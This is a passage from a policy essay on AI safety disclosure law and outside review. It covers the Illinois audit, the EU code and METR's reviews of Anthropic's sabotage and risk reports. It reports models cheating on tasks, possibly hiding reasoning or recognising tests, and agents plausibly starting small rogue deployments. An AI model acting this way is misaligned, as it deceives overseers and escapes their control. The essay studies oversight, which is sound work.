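The three laws forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban appears to cover interviews and blog posts too, because it is not limited to the required documents.

A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but careless claim would not be exempt, so the rule is stricter than the British rule on strategic reports, under which directors are liable only if they were reckless or dishonest.

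The ban on misleading statements might also cover some bad writing, because an ambiguous passage can mislead. But a reader who gives up on a dense paragraph has not necessarily been misled. The international assurance standards define misleading statements to include those that obscure important facts, while the laws contain no such definition.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Some redactions are necessary because a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could be dangerous. However, California and New York do not require anyone outside the company to check whether a particular redaction was justified.

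Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The other two states allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for counting as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably deter developers more than the fine.

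Employees are another source of information for the state because they may know what a published document leaves out, which an outside reader usually cannot tell from the text. California and Illinois protect staff who work on critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers or violations of the law. New York's amended Act has no equivalent section.

### How the Illinois audit will work

From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that later grows large enough to qualify has 90 days before the duty begins.

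The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists, as it can for a sustainability report. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result.

These independence rules leave some gaps. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act does not expressly forbid the developer from hiring a firm that helped write its framework, or from keeping the same auditor for many years. ICAEW treats both as threats to independence. The auditor must, however, disclose any conflicts of interest and how it managed them.

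The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents it published under the Act. The Act does not specifically mention interviewing staff or testing models. For security, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits may be sensible for a file on biological weapons, but an auditor who cannot take notes will have little to show anyone who later reviews the audit. The FRC found weak audit work on British annual reports because its inspectors could read the audit files.

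The audit must be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally means standards for auditing financial statements. These can help an auditor plan the work, gather evidence and supervise staff, but not judge whether a hacking test was too easy. ISAE 3000, the IAASB's general assurance standard, would be a closer fit, and an auditor might be able to justify using it as a best practice. The Act doesn't specify whether the auditor should provide limited or reasonable assurance.

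The audit report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the relevant section of the Act
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations for better compliance
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out their duties
- the auditor's methods and the kinds of information it reviewed
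- the people involved in the audit
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

If the developer does not redact the description of methods, readers should learn much more from it than from the "nothing to report" in an ordinary annual report.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. The developer writes the summary, and the Act does not require the auditor to approve it, so a developer might publish a vague or flattering summary of a critical audit. The ban on misleading statements would still apply, however, and readers could compare the summary with the redacted report.

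The developer must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, but does not have to give it to anyone. State officials can ask for access, but the Act allows redactions in what they see as well. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to receive some. An official who suspected an improper redaction might have to go to court to see the redacted text.

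A developer that fails to have an audit faces the same maximum penalties as one that makes a false statement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois will let developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead of its own only if the federal law also requires independent audits, a condition that California and New York do not impose.

### Three questions an audit could answer

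An auditor could examine whether a developer followed its framework, whether the framework is adequate, and whether the developer's public statements are true, and could reach a different answer on each.

Suppose a developer's framework requires it to test each new model on 50 hacking tasks and hold back any model that completes more than 10. The testers give a model no software tools, and it completes 8 tasks, so the developer releases it. With the tools hackers usually use, the model would have completed 30. The developer writes in its transparency report, "Our tests show that the model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks."

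| Question | Answer in this example | Does the Illinois audit reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its framework? | Yes. It ran the test, and the model stayed within the limit. | Yes |
| Is the framework adequate? | No. A test without tools underestimates what the model can do. | No |
| Are the published statements true? | No. The test does not support the claim. | Partly |

Lawyers describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Morrison Foerster describes an audit of compliance with the Act's framework requirements, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general. The Act calls for an audit of compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, false statements and redactions, but not incident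 reporting.

The section requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so the auditor must examine whether they did. This will be much easier if the framework contains precise promises. An auditor can hardly check whether a developer kept a promise of "appropriate safeguards". Assurance practitioners need suitable criteria for the same reason.

The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. The auditor can confirm that the framework describes the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the Act does not set their level. The recommendations concern compliance rather than safety. An auditor could check that the developer reviewed its own safeguards before releasing a model, because the framework must cover such reviews, but would not have to decide whether the review's conclusions were right.

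A reasonable case for this limit is that experts disagree about how to test for dangerous capabilities, and an auditor without an accepted standard would be giving a personal opinion. But a developer could receive a clean audit for faithfully following a weak framework, and readers might then conclude that its models are safe. That would be the same mistake as treating the assurance on Volkswagen's sustainability report as evidence about its diesel engines.

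The audit covers whether public statements are true, because the section that the auditor must examine bans false and misleading statements. In the example, the auditor should notice that a test without tools cannot support such a broad claim. But the Act does not require the auditor to collect the developer's statements or test them against evidence, and a false statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation. An auditor who shared Morrison Foerster's reading of the scope might not check the statements at all. The FRC found that British auditors' work varied widely when their instructions lacked detail, and the same may happen in Illinois.

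### The European code of practice

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The Commission says this covers a small number of companies with the most advanced models. These companies can show compliance with the Act in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance. The Commission's enforcement powers over these companies began on August 2, 2026.

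The main reader of the documents is the Commission's AI Office. A company that signs the code must give the office its full framework. It must also provide a full Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, and can redact that report only where national security law requires it. A company acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version containing its main justification.

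The Model Report is much closer to a risk report than anything the American states require. The company must use it to explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and which foreseeable changes would undermine its reasoning. It must also describe the limitations of its safeguards. It normally has to update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months and describe what changed.

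The company also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples give the office some evidence of its own, but if a model behaved dangerously in 5% of its test runs, a random sample of five would include at least one such run only about 23% of the time.

The public receives much less. A company must publish summarised versions of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of the Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. The code sets no standard for how clearly the company must write the summary or the full report.

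The code's commitments also do not ban companies from misleading the public. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine companies that answer its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but this protects the regulator rather than ordinary readers.

The code distinguishes whether a framework is adequate from whether the company follows it, and requires the company itself to assess both at least once a year after a model goes on the market. The company must also arrange internal assurance for its board, with external assurance "as appropriate". It does not have to publish the results of this assurance, so outside readers may learn nothing from it.

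Outside experts have a larger role in testing the models. A company that uses no independent evaluator before release must justify this to the AI Office. After release, companies normally have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and they usually cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators could discover that a model completes 30 hacking tasks rather than eight, which an auditor comparing documents might miss. But the evaluators do not have to check whether the company's report describes the results accurately.

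### The regimes compared

The last row of this table shows how a bill now before New York's legislature would change the state's law.

| Regime | Duty to write public documents clearly | Ban on misleading the public | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | None | Yes | None required, but the developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| New York's RAISE Act | None, but frameworks must be detailed | Yes | None required, with the same disclosure |
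| Illinois's SB 315 | None, but summaries must be machine-readable | Yes | Annual audit from 2028 of adherence to the framework and, in part, the truth of public statements |
| EU code, safety chapter | None | None in the code | The AI Office receives the full documents, and independent evaluators test models, with exceptions |
| New York with the proposed bill | A reviewer would identify where a framework needs more clarity and detail | Yes | Annual review of adherence, redactions and some public statements |

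Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in the New York State Senate in May 2026, and it is in committee. Its text, which appears in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, calls the reviewer a third-party verifier. The verifier would point out unclear passages only to make compliance easier to assess, so a framework could satisfy the verifier and still confuse the public. Even so, the bill is the only one of these texts that would require an outsider to comment on a developer's writing.

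The verifier would also report whether the developer's statements about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's findings. The verifier could still miss a false claim on a subject it never examined, as a financial auditor could under ISA 720.

In other respects the bill is stronger than the Illinois law. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, and state officials could inspect the unredacted report. From 2029, developers could hire only state-accredited verifiers. The sponsor's memo compares the review to an audit of a company's financial statements. The comparison is imperfect because a developer would still write the framework it was judged against, whereas companies do not write their own accounting rules.

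## How outside reviewers have examined AI risk reports

The American state laws do not require risk reports, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes them. It has let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models, criticise some of them in public. METR published reviews in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, each with an appendix on how it did the work. Readers can therefore see much more of METR's procedure than of an auditor's work on the unaudited parts of an annual report.

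The October and March reviews covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own and against its developer's wishes will contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, it might corrupt safety research or the training data of future models. The May review covered the risk that AI will automate research and development.

### The 2025 pilot

In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It examined nine ways sabotage could happen and gave three general reasons to doubt that Opus 4 would manage it: the model was unreliable at long tasks, bad at hiding its reasoning, and unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

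According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the official review began on August 20, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a full draft that showed what it planned to redact. A few METR staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts. The team also saw:

- a draft critique of the report by another team at Anthropic
- samples of data from Anthropic's tests of how its models behaved
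- the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not reached one of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities

METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgment would depend on, and asked the company to confirm or explain each one. For example, METR wanted to assume that Anthropic had never seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, and that no training had quietly reduced a dangerous capability. METR could not publish the answers, but it asked Anthropic to let employees read them so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

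To check Anthropic's answers about training, testing and monitoring, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee is unlikely to know enough to confirm all of the company's answers.

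METR uncovered one mistake by asking for more detail. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. After METR asked a follow-up question, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR attributed the error to miscommunication inside Anthropic.

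METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the difference in computing power between successive models, adjusted for improvements in methods. It acknowledged that for many claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, which mostly hid details of how the company trains its models. METR considered four things:

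- what kind of information Anthropic had removed
- whether its stated reasons were convincing
- whether it had balanced its own interests reasonably against the public's
- whether the missing information affected any of METR's disagreements with the report

METR found that the redactions were small and justified, and that the public version marked each one. But it asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about the difference in capability between models, because part of the argument depended on it, and Anthropic added some detail. Outside readers could not have judged the redactions themselves, because they can't tell whether a redacted passage hides a trade secret or something embarrassing.

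METR graded its objections to the report as minor if they were very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if they cast real doubt on a particular claim, and critical if they would probably affect the main conclusion. An earlier version of the review contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The published version contained 9 minor and 3 significant objections, some of them new, and no critical ones. One significant objection was that Opus 4 might recognise when Anthropic was testing it without mentioning this in its reasoning, which would make the test results less reliable. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

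Anthropic read METR's review before publication because METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, but it made no changes to the review. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the report team largely agreed with METR and with the internal critique, although it did not endorse every concern. The team chose to publish all three documents rather than wait until everyone agreed.

### A report and its revision

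On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced in a log of changes to its safety policy that it was publishing a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR began its official review the next day. It asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25. Anthropic sent back a revised report on March 3, and METR reviewed both versions. METR (2026) advises readers to rely on its review of the original.

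METR raised two main objections in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The first was that Anthropic had not investigated closely enough whether the model behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. The second was that Anthropic relied mainly on a small employee survey to show that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous.

METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, so Anthropic did not supply and could not have selected some of its evidence. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR cautions that its equipment and its methods of detecting cheating differed between the two models.

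Anthropic's private answers sometimes raised METR's concerns as well as easing them. For example, Anthropic told METR that one experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated Opus 4.6's ability to complete a suspicious task without attracting attention. This made METR slightly less concerned about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

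After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant and six minor objections, along with another that private correspondence had already resolved. In one of the significant objections, METR had asked Anthropic to specify more precisely which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in testable claims. METR's work suggests that a reviewer looking for errors can also get a developer to write more clearly.

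METR accepted all five redactions in the public version, though it thought one needed a more accurate label and Anthropic could reveal some of another. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published other facts that it had shared only in private.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10%. If a model misbehaved in five sessions and Anthropic examined a random tenth of all sessions, Anthropic would have only about a 41% chance of seeing any of the five.

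This time Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, although METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let developers remove confidential information but not block a review.

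### A survey of 16 employees

METR's most critical review concerned one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In that section, the company argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

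Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what METR found when it obtained the survey questions and information about the follow-up:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
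- Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, which may have encouraged them to lower their estimates.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this person as a no.
- The survey's opening told employees that it would help to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key table referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

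METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

Anthropic's sentence about the survey was short and clear but wrong. METR's longer suggested correction states that one participant did not directly answer and that the other 15, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. A readability formula would probably give the original a better score. METR could identify the error only because it had details of individual answers that the published report left out.

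METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that the model could not fully automate AI research. But progress might become dangerously fast without full automation if AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while people still chose the direction of the research.

METR agreed with the section's conclusion but judged that the section did not adequately support it. METR agreed because its own tests and months of public use had produced no sign that the model could automate research in an important field. With only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed. Later readers can use the evidence from public use, but Anthropic did not have it when deciding whether to release the model.

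METR (2026) published two versions of this review as well. The second omits one significant and one minor objection. METR dropped them before seeing the published corrections because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements.

The review also took a long time. METR started on March 6, sent Anthropic both versions on April 27, and published them in May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the February section nor the review covered.

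By August, Anthropic was reporting scores from a test of how well its models could substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an essay by a newsletter writer who follows AI companies, says that Anthropic's most capable internal model scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Such a score is more informative than a box covering 0% to 50%, although METR's criticism may not have prompted the change.

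### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

Anthropic arranged these reviews voluntarily. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. It requires an external review only if a report meets both of these conditions:

- **It covers a highly capable model.** Anthropic must have concluded that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.
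- **It is significantly redacted.** So much important information is missing from the public version that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an explanation of the policy by the research centre GovAI, describes the capability condition as a very high bar. Combining the two conditions makes some sense, since readers who can see the evidence have less need for someone to examine it for them. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and METR's May review found that Anthropic's evidence on a similar question was weak. A developer that underestimates its model might therefore decide it does not need the reviewer who could correct the mistake.

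The redaction condition may also miss evidence that a developer never put in the report. A developer can withhold as much by summarising its evidence in one sentence as by redacting ten pages. In May, Anthropic did not ask METR to assess any redactions, but the section relied heavily on unpublished material such as the survey and internal tests.

Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request a review of all or part of any risk report. The Trust must also approve the reviewer. This partly closes both gaps, because the Trust does not have to wait for Anthropic to decide that the conditions apply. But the review can be private, so the public might not learn what it found.

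The policy sets stricter terms for reviewers than METR's earlier agreements did:

- They must understand how tests of AI models can mislead.
- They must have reasons to be candid. Anthropic should not choose a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on companies like it.
- The reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic. Nor can the people doing the review or their superiors, who also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.
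- They can publish whatever they like except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review.

If Anthropic follows the last of these terms, it can no longer veto a critical review. But the review might still come too late to influence a decision, because Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report before it goes to the reviewer. The company then gives the report to the board and the Trust, and has up to a week after that to send it to the reviewer, who has 30 days to comment.

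The policy also calls for a different third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. A developer could pass this check, like much of the Illinois audit, even if its reasoning about risk was poor.

Anthropic published its next full risk report on August 14, 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions, from very low to low. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust had not requested an external review and urged it to do so next time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does include Claude's review of the misalignment section. That review may identify real weaknesses in the argument, but it is not independent, because Anthropic trained and operates Claude.

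METR had commented by late October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that METR questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's comments do not necessarily mean that the Trust had used its power, because METR's earlier reviews all began before the Trust had that power.

### An outsider's own assessment

When METR reviews a risk report, it looks for faults in the developer's argument. It can also criticise an argument that the developer left out, as it did in May, but the developer still chooses the main questions. METR tried a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which it wrote itself after collecting evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

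METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also provided private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and the results of an exercise inside Anthropic to find weaknesses in the company's safeguards.

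METR organised the evidence by asking whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start rogue deployments. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small ones, but could not have made them very hard to detect and stop. It expected the latter to become substantially easier for the agents within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The companies could not veto METR's public report. METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what private information METR could publish. A week before publication, METR sent all four companies a draft of the public report and made minor edits in response to their comments.

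However, METR lists several concessions that it made to get companies to take part:

- Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, until it had approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise private details. METR mentioned this only when it thought that the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.
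- It tried not to invite prominent comparisons between companies.

METR says that its work depends on good relations with developers and that this affected its decisions. A commenter on the report argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. Readers can take this into account because METR disclosed it, but they can't know how the report would have read without the concessions. Readers comparing AI developers would want to know which one had a given problem, just as an investor comparing two chemical companies would want to know which one had cracked tanks.

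METR has also worked with OpenAI on narrower questions, using a similar assurance checklist when it evaluated GPT-5. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its recommendations on OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's follow-up. That review covered experimental methods rather than a finished argument about risk. For the Frontier Risk Report, Google gave METR access to its internal models, which a review of published documents would not require.

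### How these exercises compare with assurance

None of the reviews was a formal assurance engagement, but they can be checked for the same elements as the assurance of a sustainability report.

| Element | October 2025 review | March 2026 review | May 2026 review | Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Clear information, sound reasoning, and METR's agreement with each claim | The same | The same | Means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment |
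| Stated level of assurance | None | None | None | None |
| Independence | Anthropic read the review before publication | Anthropic could veto publication | Anthropic could veto publication | Companies could withdraw silently but had no veto over the public report |
| Main evidence | Unredacted report, checklist and one interview | Unredacted report, answers to questions and METR's own tests | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups and METR's own tests | Access to internal models, and private information from four companies |
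| Conclusion | Agreed that the risk was low | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | Agreed, but found the report's evidence inadequate | Small rogue deployments were plausible, but not highly robust ones |

METR's reviews consider whether a report clearly explains its evidence, whereas the sustainability standard directly requires only that the report's criteria be readable. But METR's staff are experts, so a passage they find clear might still confuse a legislator or a journalist.

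The criteria are weaker on the main conclusion because "very low" risk has no agreed meaning. Two competent reviewers could accept the same evidence and disagree about whether it justifies the phrase. In the May review, METR suggested that a survey answer of less than 1% would come closer to "very low" than one of less than 50%. A risk report that defined its terms with numerical thresholds like these would be easier to check.

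METR doesn't state a level of assurance and words its conclusions positively, so a reader who sees that METR "agrees" might suppose that it has checked as much as a financial auditor would. Much of the evidence in the pilot was closer to what a practitioner collects for limited assurance, such as explanations from managers and a few attempts to confirm them. The checklist resembles the written confirmation that managers give an assurance practitioner, who cannot rely on it alone. METR's own tests of the models are stronger evidence, but they can't confirm what Anthropic did during training.

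The evidence on METR's independence is also mixed. Anthropic chose METR for the reviews, and METR needs continued access to do its work. In 2023, METR also helped develop the general idea of responsible scaling policies with a researcher who later led Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy. These ties could make a reviewer too sympathetic, although METR published its May criticism while Anthropic held a veto.

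METR is more open than most auditors about what changed. It published its objections to the original reports in March and May and listed the ones it later dropped. Researchers could use such lists to count the corrections a developer made because of a review, which they usually can't do for sustainability reports. But the number of objections isn't very informative by itself, because a developer might fix several vague sentences and leave one serious gap.

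Limited scope is also a problem. METR's May review did not cover the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, The Next Web reported. METR could not have found this by checking the section on automated research. A review of the weapons sections might also have missed it if METR had asked Anthropic whether the filters were working and the people who answered didn't know they were off. A reviewer would probably have had to compare the filter records with the chat records to find the gap.

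## How to draft a rule for readable, externally reviewed AI safety documents

No existing law or voluntary scheme requires AI developers both to write safety documents that the public can understand and to have an outsider check them. A legislator who wanted both would have to combine parts of the regimes for prospectuses, medicine leaflets and sustainability reports. The recommendations below are inferences from how those regimes have worked, and nobody has tested them on AI documents.

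The developer from the earlier example holds back any model that completes more than 10 of 50 hacking tasks. It is about to release Model K, which completed eight, and now has to publish a safety summary.

### The readers and the summary

The drafter should first decide who the readers are. Specialists need details of test methods that would lose everyone else, so one text probably can't serve both. A better choice is a short summary for the public at the front of a full report for specialists. The rule could describe the summary's readers like this:

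> The developer must write the summary for adults who follow the news but have no training in AI, biology or computer security.

The developer's own staff also need to understand the full report, because some of them decide whether to release a model and others run its safeguards. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes a similar view of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an installation is safe. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, treats the company that owns a safety case as the case's main user.

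Drafters must next decide whether the whole report must be in plain language or only the summary. Limiting the strict duty to the summary reduces compliance costs and lets specialists keep their technical terms, but the developer could then disclose bad news only in the full report. The rule should therefore require the summary to present the most serious risks first, then the test results, anything important that the developer did not test, and any known gap in a safeguard. Two pages should be enough, the same limit the SEC now sets for summaries of long risk factor sections.

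The developer's first draft reads:

> We comprehensively tested the model's offensive cyber capability before deployment. It performed below the applicable threshold under the elicitation conditions we used. We use classifiers to reduce biological misuse on all in-scope deployment surfaces, and they were highly effective in testing. External evaluators tested a pre-release checkpoint. Based on all the evidence, we judge the remaining catastrophic risk to be very low.

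Most people would learn from this only that the risk is very low. An editor can't fix it by replacing long words, because the draft leaves out how many tasks K completed and which conversations are not "in-scope". The editor finds these facts in the full report and writes:

> We think the chance that Model K will contribute to a catastrophe in its first year of use is below 1%. By a catastrophe we mean one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of damage. This figure is our judgment, not a measurement. We gave Model K 50 hacking tasks, and it completed 8. We do not release a model that completes more than 10. We did not give it the software tools that hackers normally use, and it would probably complete more tasks with them. A filter checks the public's conversations with Model K for requests for help with biological weapons. We tested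 the filter with 200 such requests in English, and it stopped 188. It does not check conversations with our staff and contractors. We paid an outside company to test an earlier version of Model K for five days. The company did not test the version we are releasing.

### Keeping the qualifications

Some experts object that simplifying a technical document makes it misleading, which can easily happen if the editor cuts qualifications. The rule should therefore require someone other than the editor to list every qualification in the full report that affects a claim in the summary, and to note where the summary includes each one.

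| Qualification in the full report | Where the plain summary includes it |
|---|---|
| K had no hacking tools in the tests. | "We did not give Model K the software tools that hackers normally use." |
| The filter missed 6% of the test requests. | "It stopped 188 and missed 12." |
| The developer tested the filter only in English. | "200 such requests in English" |
| The filter does not run on conversations with staff and contractors. | The last sentence about the filter |
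| The outside company tested an earlier version. | The last paragraph |
| The 1% estimate assumes that nobody steals K and runs it without the filter. | Missing |

The editor missed the assumption about theft because it was in a chapter on computer security. Adding one sentence to the summary fixes this: "The figure assumes that nobody steals Model K and runs it without the filter." Without it, the summary would have been slightly easier to read but misleading about its most important number.

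The other five qualifications are clearer than in the first draft, where "under the elicitation conditions employed" was the only hint that K had no tools. A long report may contain hundreds of qualifications, so the developer should be free to leave out any that could not change a reader's view of the risk. The outside reviewer can check what was left out.

### Testing whether people understand it

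A regulator could judge clarity with a formula, with its own staff, or with a test on readers. Removing the sentence about theft would have improved the summary's score on a formula, and staff who read these documents every week soon stop noticing jargon. The best model is probably the European test for medicine leaflets, in which 16 of 20 ordinary readers must find and understand the answer to each question. ONR lists language that users can't understand as a symptom of a poor safety case, and suggests that the lack of a usability test may be a cause.

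The outside reviewer, who has seen the evidence, should write the questions and answers. A good question tests whether the reader understood a qualification as well as the headline result. For example, an interviewer could ask how many of the 50 tasks K would complete if a hacker gave it the usual tools. The right answer is that nobody has tested this but the number is probably higher than eight, so anyone who answers "eight" has misunderstood the summary.

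A separate research firm could run the interviews. The reviewer can tell the developer which passages failed but, to stay independent, should not rewrite them.

### Asking an AI model instead

A plain-language rule might seem unnecessary because many readers could ask an AI model to summarize the full report. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports that nearly half of the 2,175 retail investors surveyed already used generative AI. A capable model that also had the full report could probably explain the developer's first draft well.

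But people may not ask for summaries. Li's *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact* describes a study of more than 1.7 million questions about shares on a Chinese AI platform. Only 3.3% asked for a summary. Users more often wanted help interpreting information, such as the causes and effects of an event. Favourable company forecasts prompted fewer extra questions when they were longer or covered more topics, perhaps because investors already had the explanation they needed.

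There is better evidence for giving everyone the same summary. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (Wong, Yi and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,105 Chinese companies that held online meetings about their annual reports. A random group of companies had a link added to a five-point summary written by an AI model. Those companies received an average of 19.86 questions from investors, compared with 14.27 for the others. Investors who had asked nothing the year before were especially likely to ask about topics in the summary. The average link got only 23 clicks, about one for every ten participants. The results are preliminary, and more questions do not necessarily mean that investors understood the reports.

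Machine summaries can also change a document's tone. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) found that ChatGPT's summaries of positive company documents were more positive than the originals, and its summaries of negative ones more negative. If the same happened with a safety report, a cautious reassurance could become a confident one. This evidence is weak now, because models have improved a great deal since then and Nikolaev withdrew the paper from its online repository in October 2025 without stating a reason.

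The stronger arguments for an official summary would apply even if AI models summarised perfectly. A model's summary can't include the assumption about theft if the developer left it out of the full report. Two readers may get different summaries, and nobody is legally responsible for either. Some readers would also be asking the developer's own chatbot about the developer's risks. The rule should require an official summary, and it should also require developers to publish the full report in a machine-readable format, so that people can ask about it using whichever model they like.

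### What the reviewer checks, and how thoroughly

The rule, rather than the developer, should set the scope of the review. It should require the reviewer to check every claim in the summary, along with the parts of the full report that support those claims. This is much less work than checking a report of several hundred pages, and it covers the part most people will read.

The reviewer can begin by listing the claims. *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, suggests a table with one column for claims, one for arguments and one for evidence. This makes it easier to see when a developer has plenty of evidence but hasn't explained why it supports the claim.

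It also helps to sort the claims in the AI summary by how a reviewer could check them. The reviewer can recompute some from raw test results and compare others with internal records, while the rest are judgments.

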